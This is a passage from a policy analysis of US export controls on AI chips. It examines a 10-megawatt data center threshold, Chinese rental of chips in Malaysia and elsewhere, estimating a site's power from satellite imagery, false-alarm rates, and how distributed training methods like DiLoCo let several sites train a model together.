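| Speedmatrix or Megaspeed at YTL, Malaysia | Agreement from May 2025 | 96 MW | Above |

The first three rows assume that all the racks are at one site and that the site holds nothing else. Indosat's building in Jakarta may well have capacity for other equipment, which could put it above the 10-megawatt threshold even though INF Tech's share is modest. ByteDance's racks would exceed the threshold unless Aolani spread them over at least eight sites.

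The 10-megawatt threshold would therefore have picked out the biggest projects, but sellers would probably examine those anyway because of the money involved. It adds the most scrutiny when a small order is going to a large building. It adds none for an order like INF Tech's if the building is also small, even though that order was big enough to train a strong model.

In February 2026, Bridge Data Centres told its lenders that Zenlayer, a provider based in Los Angeles, had taken over all 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). A check of the site's power capacity would not have revealed this change. It also remained unclear what had happened to the many Nvidia servers that Nvidia had observed there the previous fall.

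### How much renting and how much smuggling

The Institute for Progress expects remote access to grow from 24% of China's computing capacity at the end of 2026 to 31% a year later. For every 100 units of computing power inside China, the amount rented abroad would rise from about 32 units to 45, an increase of about 40% relative to domestic capacity. The institute made this forecast in October, before the new rule. The forecast relies on estimates of the chips both inside and outside China, which are uncertain because few companies publish what they own or rent.

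Smuggling is even harder to measure. An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware. Speedmatrix's largest H100 order works out at about $30,600 per chip, including the server. At that price, $2 billion would buy about 65,000 chips. But The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought chips of nearly the same value and sent them to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. These are all allegations, smugglers may charge quite different prices, and court cases don't include smugglers who haven't been caught.

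The two sets of figures also can't be added together. Smuggled chips are in China, so the institute's 24% for remote access should exclude them. If the institute counted them at all, they would be in the other 76%. A report that a company used a restricted chip also doesn't show how the company got access to it. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that a former OpenAI researcher found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. They could have used rented chips, smuggled ones or both.

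Renting was probably a larger source of the newest chips for big companies than smuggling, because it was easier. National Law Review asks why anyone would divert chips to China when they could apparently sell the computing power there lawfully. Military users, however, may prefer a smuggled chip in a building they control to renting from a foreign provider that could observe or report them. Even a few smuggled chips could therefore matter more for BIS's stated concern than their share of the total suggests.

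### Why Malaysia attracted attention

In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips, well out of proportion to the size of their economies. Patel estimated in January 2025 that Malaysia had been adding about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, which is about 300 times the 10-megawatt threshold and as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel attributed some of the growth to American companies such as Microsoft but much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

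Companies also have ordinary reasons to build in Malaysia. Sixteen of the country's 27 new data centers are in Johor, which borders Singapore and has relatively cheap electricity and access to international submarine cables. The cables also make Johor convenient for Chinese users. In the arrangement the New York Times described, data traveled by fiber from Malaysia to an internet hub in Singapore and then to China.

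By March 2025 the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted servers to reach the right data centers and not "suddenly move to another ship", as Fortune (2025) reported. Monitoring shipments could help detect diversion, but it would not identify the customers renting the chips. In November 2026 a later minister said Malaysia had not opened an investigation and had seen no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*.

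Rapid growth in one region made it reasonable to examine large new sites there more closely. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organization RAND, argued on ChinaTalk that BIS had limited enforcement capacity and could not check every data center without first knowing where they all were. A size threshold reduces the number of sites to check, but Tencent's arrangement in Osaka suggests that close scrutiny of Malaysia would lead some customers to rent elsewhere.

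### Should BIS restrict rental?

Most large data centers abroad serve ordinary customers, and extra checks can delay their operators' purchases or lead them to buy from someone else. YTL says its tenants include the big American cloud companies. A provider with ordinary customers should usually be able to describe them, but the checks still burden a small provider whose contracts are confidential or whose customers change every week. It would make sense to ask most of those questions only where a new provider's order is out of proportion to its known business, as Aolani's was.

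A second argument for tolerating rental is that a provider can cut off a customer's access to chips, which is impossible once the chips have been smuggled. Rental also leaves better records than smuggling, including contracts and payments. If BIS closes off rental, some of the demand will presumably shift to smuggled chips.

The power to cut off a customer's access to chips is most useful against a company that needs them continuously, for example to answer users' requests. It is much less useful against training, because the customer keeps the finished model. INF Tech's 32 racks could complete the initial training of a model like Kimi K2 in about 17 days at 40% utilization. The US inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024, but the Entity List designation came more than two years after some of the company's orders. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia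 controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne moved to end Speedmatrix's 18-megawatt lease only after the designation. An Entity List designation blocks new supplies but does not switch off installed servers. Rental is easier to control than smuggling only if someone checks the customers before training begins.

Nvidia has argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). In response to the INF Tech report, the company criticized the previous administration's controls for helping foreign competitors. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips keeps writing software for them and has less reason to help Huawei improve its own.

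This argument is more convincing over ten years than over two. Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia for most training, so losing access would probably leave them with less computing power at first. Huawei would benefit later, if it could make enough good chips. Reuters reported on November 12 that Chinese companies were trying to secure capacity abroad before the rule arrived, which suggests they did not consider domestic chips an adequate replacement. Whether delaying Chinese developers is worth the later competition from Huawei depends on how long export controls need to work, which BIS has never specified.

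The hardest objection to answer is that US policy seems inconsistent. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider licenses for H200-class chips sent to China itself, so it seems odd to worry about a Chinese company using the same chips in Malaysia, where American allies and suppliers have more influence.

The chips these companies use abroad are often not ones the January rule covers. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the racks in Jakarta and those planned for ByteDance would not qualify. Megaspeed's H100s and H200s have a low enough TPP, but they were not exported from the United States to China under a license, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for covered companies elsewhere.

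The January rule also sets conditions that an ordinary rental contract lacked. Besides the list of remote users, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the exporter to confirm that no military or weapons user will get remote access and to describe how the recipient will screen for such users. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the recipient will not pass on trained model weights to users that the license does not disclose, unless BIS agrees. That condition addresses the weakness of cutting customers off, because it covers the trained models they take away as well as the chips they use.

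BIS therefore wanted to know who Chinese remote users were and to exclude certain ones, not all of them. This is a good reason to require disclosure for rental in Malaysia, but not to presume that a disclosed commercial user there should be refused. BIS's different treatment of Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur is hard to defend on this point.

The conditions may also be hard to enforce. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites an alleged scheme to sell servers with H200 and B200 chips to users in China without a license. The letter argues that if Nvidia could not detect buyers diverting chips meant for Southeast Asia, it is very unlikely to be able to police end users inside China. ABP Live reports that few chips have gone to China under the new policy, partly because Beijing is reluctant to promote them over Chinese ones, so the conditions have had little testing.

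## What a data center's power use reveals from outside

Anyone with a data center's address can usually estimate its power capacity from satellite images and public documents, with an error of up to about 40%. Such an estimate can distinguish a 3-megawatt site from a 50-megawatt one, but not a 9-megawatt site from a 12-megawatt one. So the fourth premise, that exporters can learn and check a site's power, is true of most sites but least reliable near the threshold. A power estimate also leaves out much of what BIS wants to know, because the cooling equipment doesn't show who rents the chips.

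### Estimating power from outside the fence

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group arrives at its figures for large AI data centers. Its researchers find candidate sites through news reports, databases and earlier work, then look for cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Permits and company statements provide some of the remaining information.

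| Evidence | What it shows | Who can get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment in satellite images | How much heat the site can remove, and so roughly its IT load | Anyone who buys commercial images | Some designs have no visible cooling |
| Air quality permits | Number and size of backup generators, often the owner and building plans | Anyone, where local authorities publish them | Plans change, and backup power can be far below peak power |
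| Substations | A large grid connection | Anyone who buys images | In China, a building often covers the equipment |
| Utility records | Contracted capacity and metered use | The customer, the utility and some governments | Metered use is usually well below capacity |
| Company statements | Planned or installed power, occasionally the chips | Anyone | Companies choose what to disclose |
| Drone footage | Type of cooling, and whether it is running | Anyone allowed to fly there | A government can refuse access |

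When nobody has disclosed the number of chips, Epoch AI relies mainly on cooling, because nearly all the electricity that servers use ends up as heat. It estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Facility power is the result multiplied by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for others.

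Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. The method was much less accurate at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

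The model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, but manufacturers' specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two. An error factor of 1.4 covers 80% of Epoch AI's estimates, which gives a range of about 7 to 14 megawatts for a site estimated at 10. The error could be larger for small sites, because most of the sites Epoch AI studies are many times bigger than that.

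Outside evidence is most useful to a seller when the buyer's misstatement is large. A recent image should be enough to show that a claimed data center is actually an office, or that a supposed 8-megawatt site is a 50-megawatt campus. The seller would need a utility contract or a site visit to find out that a site described as 9 megawatts is actually 12.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used aerial images to check the locations of large US sites. It warns that images may be out of date, that maps may lack new buildings, and that an address may belong to a different building on the same campus. Permits can help with all three problems, but local authorities differ in what they publish, even within the United States, and a seller with a customer in Southeast Asia may find nothing.

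Grid maps are less precise than images. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) trained a classifier to recognize areas with large data centers using only features such as nearby transmission lines, substations and power plants. Forty areas counted as large, 151 as small and 3 as uncertain. But each area covers more than a thousand square kilometers, and the training examples used either at least 20 megawatts or at most 5, so the result gives little evidence of how well the method works near 10 megawatts.

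Utility records are exact, but metered use understates a site's capacity and contracted capacity overstates it. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. A 14-megawatt site running at 70% averages 9.8 megawatts, so a seller who relied on its electricity bill would conclude that it is below the 10-megawatt threshold.

### Why smaller sites look ordinary

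Governments looking for undisclosed data centers have a harder task than sellers. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how small such a site can be before it becomes too hard to find. They compared three sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100). To estimate power use, they assumed 1 kilowatt per chip, which is somewhat low for H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What has a similar electrical load |
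|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few outdoor condensers | Ordinary businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work |

A data center of about 10 megawatts has unusually large cooling equipment for the size of its building. It fits into roughly 2,000 square meters but needs tall cooling towers on the ground or a large chiller plant, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, where the towers are often compact rooftop units.

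A 1-megawatt data center has no cooling towers. Its air-cooled chillers are long boxes that would not stand out, because hospitals, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have them too. A 100-kilowatt site fits inside a 12-meter container and has the same kind of outdoor cooling units as 43% of US commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their claim that satellites can find the larger sites on Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier for recognizing data centers in satellite images. In Clymer's sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

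The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's accuracy in that range is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report the total number of sites, which affects how strongly a perfect score supports the classifier. At 95% confidence, a classifier that identified 20 out of 20 sites could still miss up to 14% of such sites in general. One that identified 100 out of 100 could miss up to 3%.

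They also give no false positive rate, which matters even more in a wide search. Suppose a region has 50,000 large buildings, of which 50 are data centers above 10 megawatts, and a classifier finds all 50 but also flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 550 buildings, of which only one in eleven would be a data center above 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis. They think this is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not to establish the smallest size at which it works. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and independent methods work better together than alone. But Koopmanschap and Barten also say that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners deliberately conceal them.

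Some very large sites are hard to assess even though nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch AI, but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. That many chips probably need more than 10 megawatts. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

These limits weaken the case for lowering the threshold as chips improve. If BIS cut it to 5 megawatts and later to 2.6 to keep up with gains in energy efficiency, it would fall in the range where cooling equipment starts to look ordinary. That would be a serious problem for a government searching for undeclared sites, but it matters less for a seller, because the buyer has already told the seller where the data center is.

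### How much AI hardware Epoch AI has located

In November 2025, Epoch AI's public map covered 13 US sites with about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the computing power delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate both what is in each building and how much hardware exists in total.

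Epoch AI's map now has 99 sites with a combined facility power of 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 206 megawatts. If the 54% of the world's AI computing power that is not on the map needs electricity at the same rate, it uses about 24 gigawatts. That is enough for 2,400 data centers of 10 megawatts, though much of it is surely used in bigger ones. The map's coverage of the largest sites is impressive, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could be significant, so the map provides little information about sites near BIS's threshold.

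Sales records account for more chips than satellite images do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to specific companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to various others. They think further work could identify most of these owners, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they could fill about 170 data centers with 10 megawatts of facility power each.

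Knowing who owns a chip does not tell us where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its ownership data attributes rented chips to the cloud company and does not track which country they are in. The chips that Aolani planned to run for ByteDance in Malaysia would therefore count as Aolani's. Epoch AI treats smuggled chips separately. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power.

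### Large sites with unknown users

The fifth-largest AI data center on Epoch AI's map is in Johor, Malaysia. *DayOne Nusajaya* puts its IT power at 473 megawatts and its computing power at 584,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite and drone images, company disclosures and Epoch AI's own cooling model. It lists the owner of the chips as unknown. A tenant with an 18-megawatt lease, like the one Speedmatrix had with DayOne, would account for less than 4% of the data center's power, and its arrival or departure would probably not be visible from above.

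Not knowing the owner also makes the estimate of computing power less reliable, because Epoch AI often infers a site's chips from its owner's purchases. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 221 megawatts of IT power and Huawei chips. The site has less than half the computing power per megawatt of the Johor site. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the likely owner and user but marks both as speculative.

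Images can show whether a data center is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* treats color smears around spinning fans, water vapor above cooling towers and parked cars as signs of activity at a Huawei site. Images can also suggest that a data center, or part of one, isn't used for AI. One of the Huawei site's three zones, for example, lacks the cooling capacity that AI work needs.

It is much harder to tell what a busy site is computing. SatVu (2025), which sells heat images taken from space, published one showing activity inside a data center in Rockdale, Texas, that belongs to a bitcoin mining company. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A typical mine looks like a dangerous AI data center if judged by power alone, even though bitcoin mining hardware cannot train AI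 models.

Ordinary cloud sites are even harder to assess from outside. Pilz and Heim wrote in 2023 that AI clusters are hard to distinguish from general-purpose ones without knowing the hardware, because they use similar buildings and servers. The newest AI racks are easier to distinguish because they need far more cooling per square meter, but a building can hold both AI and general-purpose racks. Even a confirmed AI cluster looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model for a Chinese company or running a chatbot for a bank's customers.

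### How many large sites would be false alarms

Pilz and Heim's estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts is now more than three years old. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 large data centers run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Synergy's count doesn't use a 10-megawatt cutoff and leaves out all other operators, who have 52% of the world's capacity. Still, there are probably well over 1,325 sites above 10 megawatts now.

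Most recent projects are far above the 10-megawatt threshold, so it does little to distinguish one from another. Malaysia's 117 approved data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 megawatts each, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide for sites above 100 megawatts in six months.

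An invented example illustrates how many of these sites would be false alarms. Suppose the countries where BIS most wants extra checks have 1,000 data centers above 10 megawatts. Of these, 150 are buying advanced chips in quantity, 30 of the 150 rent them to a covered company, and 2 of the 30 train models for military intelligence or weapons programs.

| | All 1,000 large sites | The 150 buying advanced chips |
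|---|---|---|
| Rent chips to a covered company | 30 | 30 |
| False alarms, if any covered company is a concern | 970 (97%) | 120 (80%) |
| Train models for military intelligence or weapons programs | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms, if only that training is a concern | 998 (99.8%) | 148 (98.7%) |

The first column applies to a government that has only a list of large sites. The second applies to a seller that has received an order for advanced chips, which already rules out the 850 sites that host websites or mine bitcoin. A power threshold is therefore more useful as one question in a sales check than as a way to search for suspicious sites.

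The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites industry sources who estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. If half of the 150 sites rented chips to covered companies, only 50% of the alarms in the second column would be false by the broader standard. But the industry estimate covers all kinds of computing, so the share for advanced chips could be higher or lower.

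A data center's size may not help predict who uses it. If 20% of AI data centers above 10 megawatts rent to covered companies, and so do 20% of those below, then learning that a site is above 10 megawatts leaves the probability at 20%. The seller learns only that more computing power is at stake. There are too few known cases to tell whether larger sites serve covered companies more often.

A false alarm rate of 80% is tolerable for deciding which customers to ask a few more questions, as long as ordinary customers can answer them easily. At 98.7%, even this use is doubtful, because a seller might investigate dozens of customers without finding one of concern and start treating the questions as a formality.

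### Malaysia's plan to collect chip and power figures

On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would legally require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know where the data centers are and which operators and large cloud companies are behind them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Of the 117 approved projects, 55 were operating.

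This would be a considerable change, because Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips and data centers do not have to tell the government who their users are. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export US-made AI chips from Malaysia. But Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and then re-exported them.

Trade figures suggest that existing permits and customs records miss a lot of trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia. National totals don't show which companies were involved, but import figures for each data center would give inspectors somewhere to start.

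Suppose an operator reports importing 8,000 H100s. Their servers need 10.2 megawatts at full power, or about 13.3 with an overhead ratio of 1.3. At 60% to 80% of capacity, the site should use between 8 and 10.6 megawatts on average. If it has supposedly been running for months but uses only 3 megawatts, most of the chips are idle, in storage or somewhere else.

A smaller diversion would be much harder to notice. If 2,000 of the chips disappeared and the other 6,000 ran at 80% of capacity, the site would use about 8 megawatts, the same as all 8,000 running at 60%. Even under these simplified assumptions, a quarter of the chips could be missing without the electricity figures looking unusual, and other equipment in the building could hide a larger gap.

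Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* makes a similar criticism and adds that chips may arrive long before anyone switches them on. Reliable verification would need physical inventories or a way to track individual chips. Johari did not say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether the government would inspect sites.

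Even if operators did not report chip models, the two disclosures together would roughly indicate which chips a site uses. Server power of about 1.3 kilowatts per chip suggests H100s, while more than 3 kilowatts suggests Vera Rubin. With a chip count and a plausible model, the government can estimate a site's aggregate TPP far better than from megawatts alone.

Malaysia also plans to bill data centers for power they reserve but don't use. An operator that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for all 100. The plan is meant to free up grid capacity, but it could also make contracted capacity a better guide to a site's real size, because holding large reserves would be expensive.

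The government expects to introduce its data center bill in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Johari has since said that operators will have to declare only chips covered by US export controls. This keeps the burden down, but undeclared hardware, such as ordinary servers or Chinese AI chips, will use some of the electricity and make the comparison less exact.

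Chip and power figures can help find diverted chips because diversion removes the chips from the building. Remote access leaves the chips in place and running normally, so these figures would not distinguish a provider with Chinese customers from one with local customers. Johari said the government was still gathering customer information and did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Nvidia already requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers, but that information goes to Nvidia.

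Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that operators that provide only space and power may know little about the users. To learn about users, Malaysia would therefore have to require disclosure from the compute providers that rent space from these operators.

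## Smaller sites and sites that work together

Two 6-megawatt buildings on the same campus can train a model about as well as one 12-megawatt building. Companies now sell links that join data centers 83 kilometers apart into a single cluster. Google has trained models jointly at several sites over longer distances and slower connections, but the runs it has described are far smaller than what a 10-megawatt site can do alone. How much a 10-megawatt threshold misses therefore depends mainly on what counts as one data center.

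### What counts as one data center

A building is a single structure, usually with its own cooling. A campus is a group of buildings on the same or adjoining land, often with a shared substation. Tenant space is the part of a shared data center that one company leases, which may be a few racks or a whole floor. The extent of a cluster depends on its network, not on walls, land or leases.

Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* describes a cluster that spans several buildings in New Albany, Ohio. Meta plans for it to draw about a gigawatt and eventually contain about a million GPUs. Fast links join every 72 chips into a unit, a network in each building joins the units, and another network joins the buildings. Meta has finished the first stage and used it to train its Muse Wonder models. The power of any one building would understate what Prometheus can train.

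Three cases show how the choice of unit affects BIS's threshold. All the figures are for IT load.

**A 40-megawatt shared site with a 3-megawatt AI tenant** is four times the threshold, though the tenant itself is well below it. The wording of BIS's guidance favors counting the whole site, but this tenant may have no right to more space. Even 3 megawatts can run about 2,350 H100s, which could complete the initial training of a model like Kimi K2 in about 37 days at 40% utilization.

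If one company owns two 6-megawatt buildings on the same campus and has joined their networks, treating them as separate data centers makes little technical sense. Together they can do at least as much computing as a single 10-megawatt building unless they lose more than a sixth of their combined output. Adding the two buildings together makes equally little sense if they belong to unrelated companies and share only a substation.

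A seller supplying a 9-megawatt site with a permit to expand to 24 megawatts should probably count the expansion if it is likely to happen, as with any site built in phases. The permit alone is weak evidence of that, because a developer can hold one for years without building anything. A construction contract or a new grid connection would be stronger evidence.

### Why training used to need one site

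Developers usually divide a large training run in two ways at once. They spread each copy of the model over many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results many times per step. They also run many copies side by side, each on different training data. In each step, every copy calculates a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for each parameter. The copies wait until the slowest has finished, then average their gradients, apply the same corrections and begin the next step with identical parameters.

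The chips within a copy exchange data so often that they generally have to be in one building. Separate copies exchange data less often, but in large amounts. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters produces 200 gigabytes of corrections per step, at two bytes each. Sending them over a connection of 5 gigabits a second would take 320 seconds. If the computing for a step took 10 seconds, the chips would spend about 97% of their time waiting.

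A much faster link solves this problem. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that WhiteFiber now sells access to two data centers 83 kilometers apart that operate as one cluster over 12 strands of optical fiber. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), by WEKA, which supplies the storage system, gives the link a capacity of 136 terabits a second and a round-trip delay of 0.9 milliseconds. The 200 gigabytes would cross it in about 12 milliseconds. The delay is close to the physical minimum, since light in a fiber needs about 0.8 milliseconds to travel that far and back. These figures suggest that sites in the same metropolitan area can train a model together by the ordinary method, though they describe the link and not a training run.

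Developers of the largest models are running out of power at single sites, so they want to link sites together. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that Google's Virgo network is meant to make a whole campus work as a single system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect more distant sites. Distance still causes delays and congestion, and chips are speeding up faster than the links between them.

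### Methods that communicate less

Sites can also manage with a slower link if they exchange updates less often. In 2023, researchers at Google introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each group of chips has its own copy of the model and trains it separately for a number of steps, H. The groups then work out how far each copy has moved since the last exchange, and average the result over all M groups:

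Δ = (1/M) × Σ (parameters at the last exchange − the group's parameters now)

The method treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update a shared copy of the model, from which every group continues training. If the groups communicate only once every H steps, total traffic falls by a factor of H.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the resulting models as comparable in quality to those from standard training. But the original experiments used at most eight A100 chips and models of only 60 million to 400 million parameters, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026). A later system, Photon, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters across as many as five sites on different continents. Each site had at most two H100s, so the sites together would have needed only about 13 kilowatts.

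The original method sends the whole model at once, so it still needs a fast link for short periods. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and sends them one at a time while training continues. With 24 fragments and one sent per step, the 100-billion-parameter model in the example would need a link of about 6.7 gigabits a second, compared with 160 for a full exchange at every step.

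*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) removed the need for groups to wait for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the merged version. A group that breaks down can catch up later without stopping the rest.

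| Work | Largest model | Chips | Communication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 400 million parameters | Up to eight A100s | Exchanges only every H steps | Comparable to standard training |
| Photon | 7 billion | Up to five sites on different continents | Similar to DiLoCo | As good as training at one site, sometimes better |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, main experiments | 9 billion | Eight separate groups | About 100 times less bandwidth | Similar scores on text and image tests |
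| Decoupled DiLoCo, separate regions | 12 billion | Four US regions | Links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, 236 times less bandwidth | Similar to training at one site |

The last row comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In one of the main experiments, Douillard and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. With eight decoupled groups, the model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 with standard training.

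The measured loss of speed is also small. In another experiment, the number of chips quadrupled for half of the total computation. Perfect use of the extra chips would have cut the training time to 62.5% of the original. Decoupled DiLoCo cut it to 62%, compared with 80% for standard training. But Douillard and colleagues simulated the changing supply of chips, so the nearly perfect result is probably stronger evidence about the method's design than about the problems of running several distant sites.

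The groups don't need identical hardware either. When Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips, the slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, even before the team added further variation. The chips still worked continuously, and the model's test scores were close to those of one trained with every group waiting for the others. Sites that bought their chips in different years could therefore train a model together.

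Even without export controls, large developers have a reason to improve these methods, which can reduce the time lost to chip failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, standard training did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for training in eight decoupled groups.

### How far pooling weakens the threshold

The experiments with slow links are still small compared with what a 10-megawatt site can do. Training 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 10 megawatts of H100s could do in less than three hours. Kimi K2's initial training took about 100 times as much computing, and GPT-4's about 700 times. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compares better with standard training as models grow, which is some reason to expect it to work for larger ones. But going from 9 billion parameters to several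 hundred billion is a large increase, and problems that don't appear in a short run can ruin a long one.

Pooling also matters less than it might seem, because it mostly saves time. If two 6-megawatt sites lose nothing by working together, they can finish a training run in 45 days that would take either one 90 days alone, so a developer willing to wait doesn't need the second site. Over nine months, roughly the longest sensible training run, one 6-megawatt site of H100s could perform about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, twice GPT-4's estimated total. Pooling adds a new capability only for models too large for one site to train in that time, and there is least evidence that training over slow links works for models of that size.

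The threshold is therefore weakest for buildings on one campus or in the same metropolitan area. Fast links can make them equivalent to a single larger site, so applying the threshold to each building would badly understate what they can do together. Distant sites with ordinary connections could become a gap in the next few years, but they are not a proven one today. An older problem also remains, because a site well below 10 megawatts can train a capable model on its own.

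A few medium-sized sites are much easier to combine than many small ones. In DiLoCo, each group of chips needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, needs about 26 terabytes. That takes 320 H100s, whose servers draw about 0.4 megawatts. A 5-megawatt site has enough memory for about 12 copies, while a 100-kilowatt site has too little for one.

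Small sites also multiply fixed costs, because each needs its own grid connection, cooling, security and maintenance staff. Each site adds a link that can fail. Ten sites produce ten sets of leases and delivery records, which gives a supplier more chances to notice that the sites belong together. Regulators should worry more about two or three sites of several megawatts each than about dozens of tiny ones, at least for training large models.

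Operators also have ordinary reasons to spread chips over several sites. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs adds policy-aware failover and audit trails to AI inference grids* (2026) cites property company JLL's estimate that the average wait for a grid connection in the main data center markets is more than four years. Operators therefore put new chips in smaller buildings, shared sites and facilities they already own.

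Many of these sites are for inference, which is much easier to divide than training. Any site with a copy of the model can answer a request without exchanging data with the others, so the size of each site hardly matters. For many models, a hundred 1-megawatt sites could run as many copies as one 100-megawatt site with the same hardware.

### Adding up sites by owner

The same question of what to add together arises in US bills about electricity prices. These bills concern who pays for power lines and would not apply to a data center in Malaysia, but an export rule could use some of their definitions.

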